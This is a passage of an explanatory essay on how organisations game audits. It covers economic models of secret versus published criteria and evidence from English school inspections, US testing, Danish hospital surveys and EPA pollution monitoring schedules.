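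Alternatively, the regulator could keep the old threshold and tell the bank only whether its estimate is very high. If it is, the bank knows the asset will pass and buys it whether or not it is sound. If it is not, a sound asset has a 75 per cent chance of passing (30 in 40) and an unsound one only 43 per cent (30 in 70), so the bank buys only if the asset is sound. The share of sound assets that are bought and pass stays at 90 per cent, and the share of unsound ones falls from 60 per cent to 30.

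Partial disclosure passes more sound assets than the harder secret test does, but also more unsound ones. If the two kinds are equally common, partial disclosure is better for the public when a sound asset does more good than an unsound one does harm. Leitner and Williams find that it tends to be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or little fear of failing, because secrecy alone would then require a test so hard that it blocks good investments. The harder secret test is still better for a reader who only wants to know which assets are sound, because every asset that passes it is sound. Under partial disclosure, a sound asset is only three times as likely to pass as an unsound one (a likelihood ratio of 3).

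The policy also requires the regulator to be honest with banks about their estimates. Banks behave more cautiously when they hear that their estimate is not very high, so the regulator will be tempted to tell them all this, and once they realise it, the message will no longer influence them. Leitner and Williams suggest that when a regulator explains its model through sample portfolios, as the Federal Reserve has done, many banks might choose those portfolios because the result is predictable, which would expose them to the same losses.

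### When some organisations are better at gaming than others

A large hospital may employ a team to prepare for inspections, while a small one of the same quality may leave it to a senior nurse. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study cases where people or organisations differ in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on that for show. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about the ability to game the assessment and less about the quality they wanted to measure.

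The simplest version of the model comes from their later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). An organisation's score is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* is the score the organisation would get if nothing depended on the result, and stands for underlying quality. The organisation's gaming ability, *γ*, covers both skill and willingness. A judge, such as a funding body, raises the organisation's reward by *β* for each extra point of score. The parameter *m*, which is the same for every organisation, measures how easy scores are to manipulate or how much organisations care about the reward.

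If gaming raises every score by the same amount, a judge can subtract the increase, so only differences in gaming ability make the scores misleading. Suppose hospital A has a quality of 70 and a gaming ability of 5, and hospital B has a quality of 60 and a gaming ability of 20. With *mβ* at 0.5, A scores 72.5 and B scores 70, which is the right order. With *mβ* at 1, A scores 75 and B scores 80, so the order is wrong.

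When quality and gaming ability are unrelated across organisations, the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality is

*σ*²(*η*) ÷ [*σ*²(*η*) + *m*²*β*²*σ*²(*γ*)]

where *σ*² is the variance, a measure of how much organisations differ. The share falls if scores become easier to manipulate, if the judge reacts to them more strongly, or if organisations differ more in gaming ability. It rises if they differ more in quality, because large differences in quality are harder to hide.

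Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which both variances and *m* equal 1, and the judge wants the reward to match quality as closely as possible. A judge who ignored the scores and gave everyone the same reward would get an average squared error of 1. The formulas give the following results.

| How strongly the judge reacts (*β*) | Variation in scores that reflects quality | Average squared error |
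|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A judge who takes scores at face value sets *β* at 1, which would be right if nobody gamed. Once organisations respond, this judge does no better than one who ignores the audit. If the judge keeps collecting new data and adjusting *β* until it fits the behaviour it produces, *β* settles at 0.68. The judge would do better still by reacting less to the scores, with *β* at 0.59. Because the judge already makes the best use of the scores at 0.68, a slightly weaker reaction makes that use only very slightly worse. It also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative, and this gain outweighs the loss.

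A judge may find it hard to stick to 0.59. At that setting the scores are good enough to justify a reaction of 0.74, but reacting that strongly brings the gaming back. A single regulator might keep to 0.59, but a crowd of separate readers cannot. Frankel and Kartik expect colleges that compete for students to use test scores as fully as they can, which makes admissions less accurate. Patients who choose hospitals by their star ratings are in a similar position. *Muddled Information* also finds that letting more people see the same behaviour can make it less informative for those who could already see it. If so, a regulator that publishes ratings may learn less from them itself.

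Higher stakes make this worse. If *m* doubles to 2, the judge who keeps adjusting ends up at a *β* of 0.5, and only half of the variation in scores reflects quality, down from 68 per cent. The outcome is even worse if bad organisations tend to be the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. With strong enough incentives, a high score can then be a sign of low quality.

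### When skill at preparing is worth knowing about

The advice to react less depends on the judge not caring about gaming ability. A college might care, because a student who can prepare well for an exam may also do well in later courses. Frankel and Kartik let the judge value both quality and gaming ability, and find that the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up enough of what the judge wants to know. In the example above, with the two traits unrelated, the threshold is about 38 per cent.

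*Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian students, suggests that this case occurs in practice. Similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if richer families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at college, the outcome that universities cared about. Preparation muddled the scores, as the theory predicts, but still made them more useful to universities.

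The Brazilian result should carry over only where preparing for the audit uses the skills that the audit is meant to detect. Preparing for an exam draws on habits similar to those needed for studying at university. A hospital that can get hundreds of nurses to follow an inspection form may be well run in other ways too, but tidying records for a visit may have little in common with treating patients.

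### Hidden or unequal weights

An auditor can also publish the criteria but hide how much each one counts. Leitner and Williams describe a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which a manager sets several tasks for a worker who knows more about the job than the manager does. Under some conditions, the manager gains by choosing at random between two reward schemes. Frankel and Kartik describe the benefit as less gaming and more effort. The intuition is that people hedge when they don't know the weights. A hospital that doesn't know whether cleaning or hand hygiene will count for more has a reason to keep up both, especially if it dislikes risk, whereas it could let hand hygiene slip if it knew that cleaning would count for most of its score.

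The choice of weights can help even when everyone knows them. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a judge who sees several kinds of data should rely most on those that are hard to manipulate. A credit score may then give more weight to how long someone has had credit and less to how much of it they are using this month. A hospital checklist would give more weight to whether staff have the right training than to whether the mirrors are clean, even if both were equally good signs of quality before hospitals prepared for the inspection.

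### What the choice depends on, and whether secrets keep

If the aim is compliance, secrecy works best when the requirements are easy to meet, the penalty is large and the auditor can check a good share of the standard. The choice between secrecy and publication matters less as the share checked approaches the whole standard, because an organisation that expects the auditor to check everything gains nothing from knowing the criteria. If the aim is information, the choice also depends on how much organisations differ in their ability to game the audit. If they differ little, a judge can correct for gaming even when the criteria are public.

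A larger penalty favours secrecy, because even a small chance of a check becomes worth worrying about. But it also makes the criteria harder to keep secret, because the audited party has more to gain from discovering them. Lazear notes that teachers have little reason to find out how they will be monitored when not much depends on it, and that they start looking once the stakes rise.

Audited parties can learn secret criteria without a leak, because auditors repeat themselves and organisations compare notes. Lazear cites Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, who observed that one test always asked about regular polygons and never about irregular ones, a pattern teachers could learn from past papers. Leitner and Williams point out that if a bank can predict the regulator's model more cheaply than it can measure its own risks, it may spend its money on prediction. Secrecy would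 then cause the wasted effort it was meant to prevent, and publishing the model could be better.

A partial leak is especially bad for someone reading the audit results. Suppose an auditor secretly checks 20 of 100 requirements at 100 hospitals, with a penalty of 10, and that meeting a requirement costs 1 for half the hospitals and 3 for the other half. If the checks stay secret, the 50 low-cost hospitals meet the full standard and pass, while the other 50 meet none of it and fail. Now suppose that 30 per cent of each group learn which 20 requirements the auditor will check. These 30 hospitals meet only those 20 and pass. Average compliance falls from 50 requirements to 41, which is still about twice what the auditor would get by publishing the list. But 65 hospitals now pass, and only 35 of them meet the full standard. The leak has made hospitals with good contacts better able to game the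 audit than hospitals without them.

The models also assume that organisations know the odds of a check and weigh them rationally against the cost. A hospital manager may not know how likely a particular check is, and may overreact to a recent scandal or assume that inspectors never visit some parts of the building. Lazear also treats each requirement as separate, although a hospital that trains its staff properly will meet many requirements at once. If training is the cheapest way to meet the 20 announced requirements, announcing them could also improve compliance with the other 80, and the case for secrecy would be weaker than his model implies.

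## What have studies of school inspections and school tests found?

The models predict when an organisation will do only what an auditor checks, but not how many organisations do this or how informative an audit result remains when they do. Schools are a good place to study these questions because many face both inspections, where the criteria are public but inspectors choose what to ask, and tests, where teachers can study last year's questions.

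### What head teachers admit

De Wolf and Janssens reviewed the research on school inspection in 2007 and found wide agreement that it had side effects but little good evidence of how common these were. Most of the evidence on staging came from England. In a survey by Fitz-Gibbon and Stephenson-Forster (1999), 81 per cent of head teachers claimed that inspectors had not seen their school in its normal state. In an earlier survey by Brimblecombe and colleagues (1996), only a third of teachers suggested that the inspector had not seen a typical lesson. Both figures could be right, since a school can put up new displays and rewrite its policies while most lessons stay much the same.

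In a survey that began in 2011, Jones, Tymms and colleagues put five statements to head teachers in seven European countries (*The unintended consequences of school inspection*, 2017). They had already sorted the countries by how much pressure schools felt to do well. England and the Netherlands had the most pressure, and Switzerland and Austria the least. An English school with a bad report could lose pupils, receive extra inspections or, in extreme cases, close. Ireland, in the middle group, published inspection reports, but Irish law forbade league tables and schools faced no formal sanctions.

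More than 1,100 heads rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the percentage who chose 4 or 5, with the high-pressure countries at the top.

| | Discourages new teaching methods that do not fit the inspectors' criteria | Inspections have narrowed teaching | Inspections have refocused teaching | Data sent to inspectors flatter the school | Preparation is mainly paperwork |
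|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 9 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 15 | 51 | 65 | 15 | 52 |
| Sweden | 12 | 9 | 32 | 2 | 79 |
| Ireland | 4 | 12 | 34 | 14 | 37 |
| Czech Republic | 7 | 19 | 7 | 2 | 84 |
| Switzerland | 34 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 70 |
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 46 |
| All heads | 10 | 15 | 31 | 7 | 58 |

Narrowing is much more common where the pressure is high. The figure of 19 per cent for the Czech Republic is probably a misprint, because it does not fit the low average and small spread that Jones and colleagues give for the same answers. A head teacher's country accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in answers about narrowing, but only 4 per cent of the variation in answers about flattering data.

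Pressure doesn't explain everything in the table. Swiss heads were the most likely to discourage new teaching methods, although their inspections were among the mildest. Paperwork took up most of the preparation in the Czech Republic, where, as Jones and colleagues point out, inspectors mainly checked that schools followed regulations.

Self-reports are better at showing that a practice exists than at showing how common it is. A head gains nothing by admitting that the school's data make it look better than it is, so the true figure is probably higher than 7 per cent. Jones and colleagues tried to check the heads' honesty by also asking teachers in England and the Netherlands whether their head discouraged new methods. In 80 per cent of cases, the head's and teacher's answers from the same school were within one point of each other. This is weak evidence of honesty, because most heads chose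 a low number, and two people who both choose low numbers can hardly differ by more than a point. If English teachers' answers had the same spread as the heads' but were otherwise unrelated to them, about three quarters of the pairs would still have been within one point.

Few heads replied in some countries. Only 4 per cent of Irish primary schools responded, and the Dutch percentages are based on 46 schools. In England, Jones and colleagues compared the schools that replied with those that did not, and found no significant differences in exam results, inspection ratings or share of poor pupils.

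The heads' answers would be ambiguous even with a better response rate, because a head who agrees that inspections have "refocused" teaching may be describing an improvement. The survey also compares countries by how much pressure schools felt, not by how much they knew about the criteria. England's schools also faced public exam results and league tables, which could narrow teaching by themselves. Finally, the answers do not show whether inspectors misjudged any school.

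Ehren and colleagues report that English schools with lower grades were particularly likely to say they had narrowed their teaching. The researchers suggest that pressure to improve quickly leads these schools to use quick fixes. If so, a better grade at the next inspection is weaker evidence about the school as a whole.

Preparation may also harm the work that inspectors come to judge. Rosenthal (2004) found that schools' exam results dipped in the year of an inspection. He attributed this to staff spending time and energy on the visit that would otherwise have gone to their pupils.

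### Rehearsals and early warnings

A case study by Perryman, who co-wrote the review by Ehren and colleagues, describes staging inside an English secondary school, Northgate. The school had recently come out of special measures, Ofsted's category for failing schools. Its teachers had found that the best way out was to act all the time as if inspectors were watching. Another inspection was now due, and under the 2003 rules the school had eight weeks' notice.

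Departments spent a training day on lesson plans, which all had to follow the same format. The lead inspector had asked to see the work of two strong, two middling and two weak pupils in each year, and staff looked for weak pupils whose books weren't too bad. They rehearsed meetings, including the morning staff briefing, so at the real one teachers made announcements that most of their colleagues had heard the Thursday before. About 20 of the most troublesome pupils spent the week on trips, some of them at an outdoor activity centre. A governor who knew Ofsted advised senior managers to name strengths in the school's written self-evaluation without overplaying them, and to mention weaknesses along with plans to fix them.

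Some of these steps would mislead an inspector much more than others. A standard lesson plan may change little about the lesson, but sending 20 difficult pupils away on a trip changes how every classroom and corridor looks. A school with somewhere to send them can arrange this quickly. The trip also does nothing for their classmates, since the 20 are back the following week.

Some schools hold mock inspections, in which senior staff or hired consultants play the inspectors and grade the school against Ofsted's criteria. These can uncover faults that the school then fixes, and also teach staff what to say. Heads who want a cheaper option can download The Key's *Ofsted pre-inspection checklist and reminders*, which lists what to do once Ofsted has called and what information the school must have ready.

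Schools have also tried to work out when inspectors are coming. Inspectors read a school's website before they visit, so unusual traffic can reveal an upcoming inspection. Murphy, who runs a group of English schools, objects to this use of traffic data in *Heads' sharp practices to game Ofsted only raise the stakes*. He argues that a week's warning is too short for a weak school to make real changes, so it mainly helps those who want to send disruptive pupils or weaker staff off site for the day, or fill the building with borrowed managers. He names no schools and gives no figures, but he is confident that people in the sector know where it happens.

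Ofsted has disputed that such tricks are common. In January 2012, according to Ehren and colleagues, the press reported claims that schools were borrowing good teachers and paying badly behaved pupils to stay away. One of Ofsted's directors replied that people had raised only a handful of concerns about misrepresentation in more than 5,500 inspections the year before. She added that inspectors who looked at attendance and staffing records would readily notice a sudden change. Her point about records is fair, but Ofsted could count only the cases that somebody reported. Four days later the chief inspector announced a plan to stop giving schools notice of regular inspections, so that inspectors would see schools "as they really are".

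### Inspectors' ratings and what pupils and parents think

If staging deceived inspectors completely, their ratings would add nothing to what parents could learn about a school elsewhere. In *The School Inspector Calls*, Hussain (2013) tested whether this was true of English state schools in the later 2000s, when schools had at most two to three days' notice of an inspection. Between 2006 and 2009, inspectors rated 13 per cent of schools Outstanding, 48 per cent Good and 33 per cent Satisfactory, and failed 6 per cent.

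The inspectors relied heavily on test scores. If a school fell by ten places in a national ranking out of 100, its chance of failing its next inspection rose by three percentage points, which is a large increase when only 6 per cent fail. Parents can look up test scores themselves, so ratings that merely repeated the scores would look accurate but add nothing. The inspectors did more than repeat them, since about a quarter of the schools in the bottom quarter for test scores were still rated Good or Outstanding. These ratings told parents something useful only if the inspectors were right to depart from the scores.

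To find out, Hussain used a national survey that inspectors did not see. In it, 14-year-olds said how likely their teachers were to keep order, set and mark homework, and make pupils work to their full capacity. Parents said how satisfied they were with matters such as discipline and their child's progress. The survey works as a held-out check because a school preparing for inspectors had no reason to prepare for the survey too.

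Hussain compared schools in the same local authority with similar test results and similar numbers of poor pupils, and adjusted for the backgrounds of the pupils who took part. Pupils rated their teachers 0.21 standard deviations higher at schools that inspectors had rated two grades higher, such as Outstanding instead of Satisfactory, and 0.15 higher at schools 50 places higher in the test ranking. Parents' satisfaction was also 0.17 standard deviations higher at schools rated two grades higher, but it was not clearly related to the test ranking after Hussain adjusted for the inspectors' rating.

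A gap of 0.21 standard deviations is small between individual pupils. If we picked one at random from each kind of school, the pupil from the better-rated school would have the higher score about 56 per cent of the time. But individual pupils differ from each other much more than school averages do, so the rating is more useful for comparing schools than this figure suggests. The gap is also what the rating adds after accounting for test scores, which most parents will already know.

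### What happened after a school failed

Hussain also studied whether schools improved after failing an inspection. Simply comparing their test results before and after would exaggerate the improvement. Some schools fail partly because of an unlucky year, and their scores would have recovered anyway.

The English school calendar made it possible to separate the effect of failing an inspection from natural recovery. Pupils aged 11 took national tests in the second week of May, and schools received the results in mid-July. A school that failed its inspection between September and November had several months to respond before the tests. A school that failed in June had no time to respond because its pupils had already taken the tests, but the inspectors didn't yet know the results. Both groups had therefore failed on the same kind of evidence, so any natural recovery should have appeared in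 both. The groups also had similar earlier test scores, previous ratings and shares of poor pupils.

The schools that failed early scored higher in May, by 0.12 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 to 0.09 in English. Hussain equates this gain with a third to a half of a normal year's teaching, and the schools made it in eight months at most.

Failed schools had an incentive to game the tests, and Hussain looked for three signs that they had. One was weaker pupils missing from the tests, but adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds hardly changed the results. Another was schools concentrating on pupils near the pass mark that the government used as its main target. The largest gains, however, went to pupils in the bottom quarter at age 7 (0.20 in mathematics and 0.14 in English), while those in the top quarter gained 0.05 and 0.03.

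His third test comes closest to measuring lost information. Pupils who have only learned how to answer one test should do no better on a different one three years later, at another school. When the pupils from failed schools took national tests at 14, they were still ahead by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, about half of the original gain. Gains from teaching often fade even when nobody has a reason to inflate them, so the loss of the other half is not good evidence of gaming, though some may still have occurred.

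*School inspections* (Hussain, 2011), an earlier summary of the same research, is a little more cautious. It reports mixed evidence on whether teachers favoured pupils near the pass mark, though it finds no group of pupils who lost out. The later academic version, *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015), adds that inspections had no apparent effect on test scores at highly rated schools. The schools that improved were the ones that had failed and faced sanctions. This makes it less likely that schools learned much from the inspectors' visit and feedback alone.

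### Why staging and useful ratings can go together

Hussain's findings don't contradict the heads who said inspectors had not seen their school as it normally was. For one thing, schools were by then getting much less notice. Northgate had eight weeks to standardise its lesson plans and rehearse its meetings, while the schools Hussain studied had a few days.

Staging also distorts ratings less when all schools do it equally well, because the better schools may still look better. Inspectors can allow for some of it. They also talk to pupils and look through their work, and a school can't produce a year's worth of exercise books in two days.

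Hussain's three tests for gaming concern what failed schools did to their pupils' test results, not whether schools had staged the inspection itself. A school could have sent its most difficult pupils away during the inspectors' visit and still passed all three.

His results show that the ratings still carried a useful amount of information, but not how much staging had already removed. The criteria were public throughout the period, so he had no ratings from a time when schools didn't know them. If no school had prepared, the two-grade gap that went with a difference of 0.21 standard deviations might have gone with a difference of 0.3, or it might still have been 0.21.

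Heads have strong personal reasons to prepare for inspections. Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) find that inspection ratings substantially affect heads' salaries and how many heads leave state schools. Heads can therefore be expected to try to influence the result, so their preparation alone is not much of a reason to dismiss a rating.

### What English schools know in late 2026

Ofsted revised its single-word judgements of schools on 2 September 2024 (Department for Education, 2024) and introduced a new inspection framework in November 2025 (Ofsted, *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates*, 2026). Inspectors now grade each area of a school's work separately on a five-point scale.

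Schools can read the standards for each grade in Ofsted's *State-funded school inspection toolkit* (2026). The instructions to inspectors are also public, so a head can find out that inspectors start from the "expected" standard in each area, and which documents they read before they arrive. Inspectors also ask leaders where they think the school falls on the five-point scale, during a planning call that may last 90 minutes. A head who has studied the standards can prepare a good answer.

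Schools know much less about when they will be inspected. According to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), most can expect a full inspection about every four years, and the law requires one within five school years of the last. The lead inspector normally phones on a Monday morning, and a two-day visit can start the next day. A head who has heard nothing by mid-morning on Monday can usually assume there will be no full inspection that week. The main exceptions are visits that Ofsted has already postponed once; weeks after a holiday, when the call may come on Tuesday; and inspections without notice, when the school gets a call about 15 minutes before the inspectors arrive.

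Schools now normally get one day's notice, rather than none as planned in 2012, but that is still much less than the eight weeks Northgate had. Current practice also limits what a school can learn from its website traffic. Ofsted tells inspectors that they may look briefly at their background material before the first telephone call and return to it later in the day. If an inspector first opens the school's website on Monday morning, even an alert head gains only an hour or two of warning. The head would get the week's warning that worries Murphy only if the inspector had browsed the site earlier.

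The new grades could lead schools to prepare more or less for inspections. Under the old system, a one-word overall grade could ruin a school's reputation. Parents now see several grades, so schools should fear any one of them less. But a grade of "needs attention" in a single area brings inspectors back for monitoring, so schools have more thresholds to stay above. Hussain's results come from the old four-point scale and may not hold for the new one.

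### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Researchers can measure lost information more directly with tests than with inspections, by giving students a second test of the same subject that they weren't prepared for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) used this method. Koretz is the testing specialist whose regular polygons example Lazear borrowed.

The study took place in a large American school district that pressed its schools to raise scores on a commercial multiple-choice test. In the 1980s the district had replaced this test with a competitor's. Average third-grade mathematics scores (ages eight to nine) fell by about half a school year on the new test, then climbed back to roughly their earlier level over the next few years. The official results alone would have suggested that achievement had dropped and then recovered.

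The researchers then gave a sample of classes the old test, which their teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them for. The pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than on the new test. The simplest explanation is that they had become better at the new test without becoming much better at mathematics, as earlier pupils had done with the old one. Pupils might also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this can't explain the similar fall when the new test first came in, because that test counted from the start.

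Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found that scores in Texas rose much more on the state's own test, which it used to judge schools, than on a national test that had few consequences for teachers. Tymms (2004) concluded that teaching to the test explained part of the rise in scores at English primary schools. Part of that rise may still have been real improvement, and Sturman (2003) argues that some of the test preparation she found in English schools was good for pupils.

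Inflated scores put schools in the wrong order only if some schools inflate theirs more than others, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Studies in Chicago, Texas and Florida found that schools classified more low-scoring pupils as having special educational needs once their results had consequences, which often kept those pupils' marks out of the average. Ehren and colleagues describe this as something schools at risk of failing do, which would make weak schools look more like strong ones. But Hanushek and Raymond (2005) found no clear sign of this reclassification in national data. Ehren and Swanborn (2012) found some in the Netherlands, with no important difference between high- and low-performing schools, so it may have had little to do with the inspectors.

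Ehren and Swanborn found that in more than 5 per cent of the Dutch schools they studied, teachers gave pupils improper help even though inspectors were observing the test. Some teachers only explained a question, while others prompted pupils with the right answer.

### Predictable questions

The teachers in Koretz's district needed to know only what sort of questions would be on the test, without seeing it in advance. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) looked at this kind of knowledge in three American states. Each state published standards for what pupils in each year ought to know, and its annual tests could cover only some of them.

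The tests that Jennings and Bearak studied favoured some standards year after year and left others out, and a small number of standards often accounted for a large share of the marks. A teacher could see from a few old papers which standards were worth spending time on. Jennings and Bearak compared pupils' answers to different questions on the same test and found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in earlier years. This suggests that teachers had concentrated on what they expected to come up.

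Another possible reason for this is that the states may have tested some standards often because they were central to the subject, and teachers would then have spent more time on them whatever was in the test. Even then, a pupil's score is a better measure of how well they know the standards that usually come up than of how well they know the rest. A reader who takes it as a measure of the whole syllabus will overestimate the pupil's knowledge.

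Teachers say they do little of this. In a survey that Ehren and colleagues report, teachers in England and the Netherlands disagreed, on average, with every statement about coaching pupils or drilling them for tests. The Dutch teachers were somewhat more likely to look at last year's test when planning lessons, and the English teachers were more likely to have pupils practise on old papers. Like the heads' answers, these are self-reported, and a low average can hide a minority who do a great deal of coaching or drilling.

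### Known criteria and known questions

The test studies mostly measure the effect of knowing the questions, although they are often cited as evidence against publishing criteria. In Koretz's district, teachers knew all along what mathematics third-graders were supposed to learn. Pupils did worse on the old test than on the new one, which covered the same subject, because they had practised for the new test's particular questions and format. If the teachers' knowledge had been enough to inflate the scores, pupils should have done about as well on both tests.

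The states that Jennings and Bearak studied are an intermediate case. The full list of standards was public, and so was the pattern showing which ones the test would probably include. These states were close to Lazear's example of an auditor who announces 20 checks out of 100, except that they revealed the likely checks unintentionally. If the test had been less predictable, teachers with the same published list would have had less reason to leave any standards out.

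Schools facing inspection know the criteria but not the exact questions. The survey by Jones and colleagues suggests that knowing the criteria is enough to change what schools teach, at least where inspectors can do them serious harm, but Hussain's results suggest that the ratings still carry some information. Neither study compared schools that knew the criteria with schools that did not, so we can't tell how much better the ratings would be if Ofsted kept its standards secret. The ratings may have stayed informative because inspectors, unlike tests, can follow up an answer they don't believe.

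An inspection can still become something like a known test. Northgate's inspectors told the school beforehand which kinds of pupils' books they wanted and let it choose the pupils. The same could happen with the question inspectors now ask every school about its place on the five-point scale. If most heads learn to answer it in the words of the published standards, a good answer will mainly show that the head has read the standards.

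## How much depends on knowing the date or the sample?

Shorter notice makes staging harder, as it presumably did for English schools when they lost their eight weeks' warning. How much more an inspector learns as a result is less clear. The most direct evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers sent surveyors to some hospitals on the expected date and to others about three months early.

### Surprise visits in Danish hospitals

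Denmark's public hospitals had undergone accreditation visits since 2010, always on dates they knew in advance. Critics said that these visits showed surveyors an "arranged reality", and doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients. The accreditation institute therefore paid for a randomised trial, described in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017). Of the country's 30 public hospitals, 23 took part, and 12 of these were randomly assigned an unannounced visit and 11 an announced one.

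A hospital that knows an unannounced survey is coming may stay on alert for months. *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), the trial's protocol, explains how the researchers avoided this. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors. Such meetings normally come straight after a survey, so every hospital expected the surveyors in the two days before the meeting. The surveyors visited the 12 hospitals in the unannounced group about three months before that. Nine surveyors carried out all the visits, in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, and assessed 113 indicators in areas such as patient identification, medication and safe surgery.

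The visits produced 16,202 usable ratings. Surveyors found full compliance in 96.0 per cent of ratings at the hospitals visited unannounced and 96.5 per cent at the others. After adjustment for differences between the indicators, the unannounced group scored 0.6 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.51 points lower to 1.31 points higher), a gap that chance could easily produce.

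The researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of 5 points, with failures rising from 5 per cent of ratings to 10. The interval excludes a gap that large, but not smaller ones that a regulator would still care about. The announced hospitals failed only 3.5 per cent of their ratings, so another 2.5 points would mean about 70 per cent more failures.

Ehlers and colleagues calculated their interval by repeatedly redrawing the 23 hospitals at random, so it reflects how much the hospitals' scores actually varied. Its limits are approximate, because 23 hospitals are few and 22 of the 100 redraws gave no usable result. There is also some reason to wonder whether the interval is too narrow. Ratings from the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so 700 of them contain less information than 700 from different hospitals. The researchers had assumed a within-hospital correlation of 0.01 but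 measured 0.11, a figure the published interval does not depend on. Taken at face value, 0.11 makes the 16,202 ratings worth only about 200 independent ones and implies an interval of roughly 5 points either side of the estimate, wide enough to include the 5-point gap. If the 0.11 is instead on a log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes, it implies an interval close to the published one.

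A more serious weakness is that the hospitals had little reason to make themselves look better than usual, because they knew the results would stay private and could not affect their accreditation. Even ordinary Danish surveys had no formal financial consequences, although the public could read the results online. Managers who expected a visit may have carried on as usual, which would make the two groups alike. Before they had any results, Simonsen and colleagues warned that if this happened, the trial would underestimate the effect of surprise. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumours that some hospitals had decided to do nothing, but could not confirm them.

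Both groups also knew the standards and had several years' practice in meeting them, so the trial tested only the effect of knowing the date. Surveyors found that all 23 hospitals fully complied with two safety-critical standards, on treating cardiac arrest and following up worrying observations, so those two results showed no differences between hospitals.

An earlier Australian pilot, which Simonsen and colleagues summarise, did find a difference. Organisations in two accreditation programmes did worse in a survey with two days' notice than in their previous survey, which they had known about well ahead. The result was only just statistically significant. Because the pilot compared each organisation with its own earlier result, other changes between the two surveys could also explain the difference.

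Neither study had a held-out check, so neither shows whether surprise visits were better at telling good hospitals from bad. There is some evidence that accreditation results can make this distinction. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, describes studies of the American and Danish schemes in which patients were less likely to die at hospitals with high compliance than at those with low compliance. Other studies found no relationship.

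### What changes when surveyors arrive

The Joint Commission visits American hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation, and many hospitals train their staff in "survey readiness". The staff don't know which week the surveyors will come, but they all find out soon after the surveyors arrive.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality during Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether care changed during survey weeks. They used records from 2008 to 2012 for patients at 1,984 hospitals who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Among patients admitted during a survey week, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12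 percentage points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, the actual fall in mortality was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes produced by the reshuffled dates.

A gap of 0.12 percentage points is small for any one patient, but across the 244,787 admissions in survey weeks it would amount to about 290 fewer deaths, if the surveys caused it. Mortality fell more at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent, or by 0.38 points after adjustment.

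The improvement did not seem to come from what surveyors focus on. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in one common hospital infection or in their other measures of patient safety. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School news article by Miller, reports the researchers' view that doctors and nurses probably became more vigilant in general, as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Because a visit is "an enormous fire drill for hospitals", Jena had thought it might distract staff and harm patients.

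Surveyors on a surprise visit therefore see a hospital's usual equipment, staffing and past records, but the staff may already be working more carefully than usual. The larger fall at teaching hospitals suggests some hospitals react more than others, perhaps because they have more staff and put more into preparing for surveys. The distortion looks small when measured by deaths, but it could be larger for things surveyors score directly and staff can change at once, such as note-keeping.

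This reaction may also help explain the Danish result. Surveyors spent two days at every hospital in both groups, so staff everywhere had time to notice them and take more care. The trial could detect only what hospitals did before the surveyors arrived.

### Air monitors on a published calendar

Local governments in the United States know in advance when many of their air pollution monitors will run, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year's monitoring dates at the end of the year before. Monitors that trap particles on a filter need people to collect and analyse the samples, so the EPA lets many sites take a reading only one day in six. By the agency's own 1993 figures, this cuts the annual cost from $41,000 to $21,000. A county whose readings exceed the legal limits faces stricter controls on its factories, and can lose federal approval for road projects if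 the problem persists.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared the air on monitored and unmonitored days using 13 years of data from a NASA satellite. The satellite passes over at about 10.30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air block sunlight. Its readings cover squares 10 kilometres wide and the whole column of air above them, so they are less precise about the air people breathe than a monitor on the ground. But they exist for every day of the six-day monitoring cycle, and the EPA did not use them to judge counties, which makes them a good held-out check. The cycle also falls evenly across weekdays and seasons, so little except the monitoring should differ between the two kinds of day.

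| Type of site | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| Same, when the county's previous month was above the annual limit | More than 7% |
| Monitored one day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day (using the one-in-six calendar) | None detectable |
| Mostly one day in six, for pollutants with no legal limit | None detectable |
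| One day in six, after the monitor closed | None detectable |

This pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule. The gap appears where a reading can lead to penalties, and it is largest where a county has recently come close to a penalty. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests people had been cutting pollution on monitored days without polluting more on other days to compensate.

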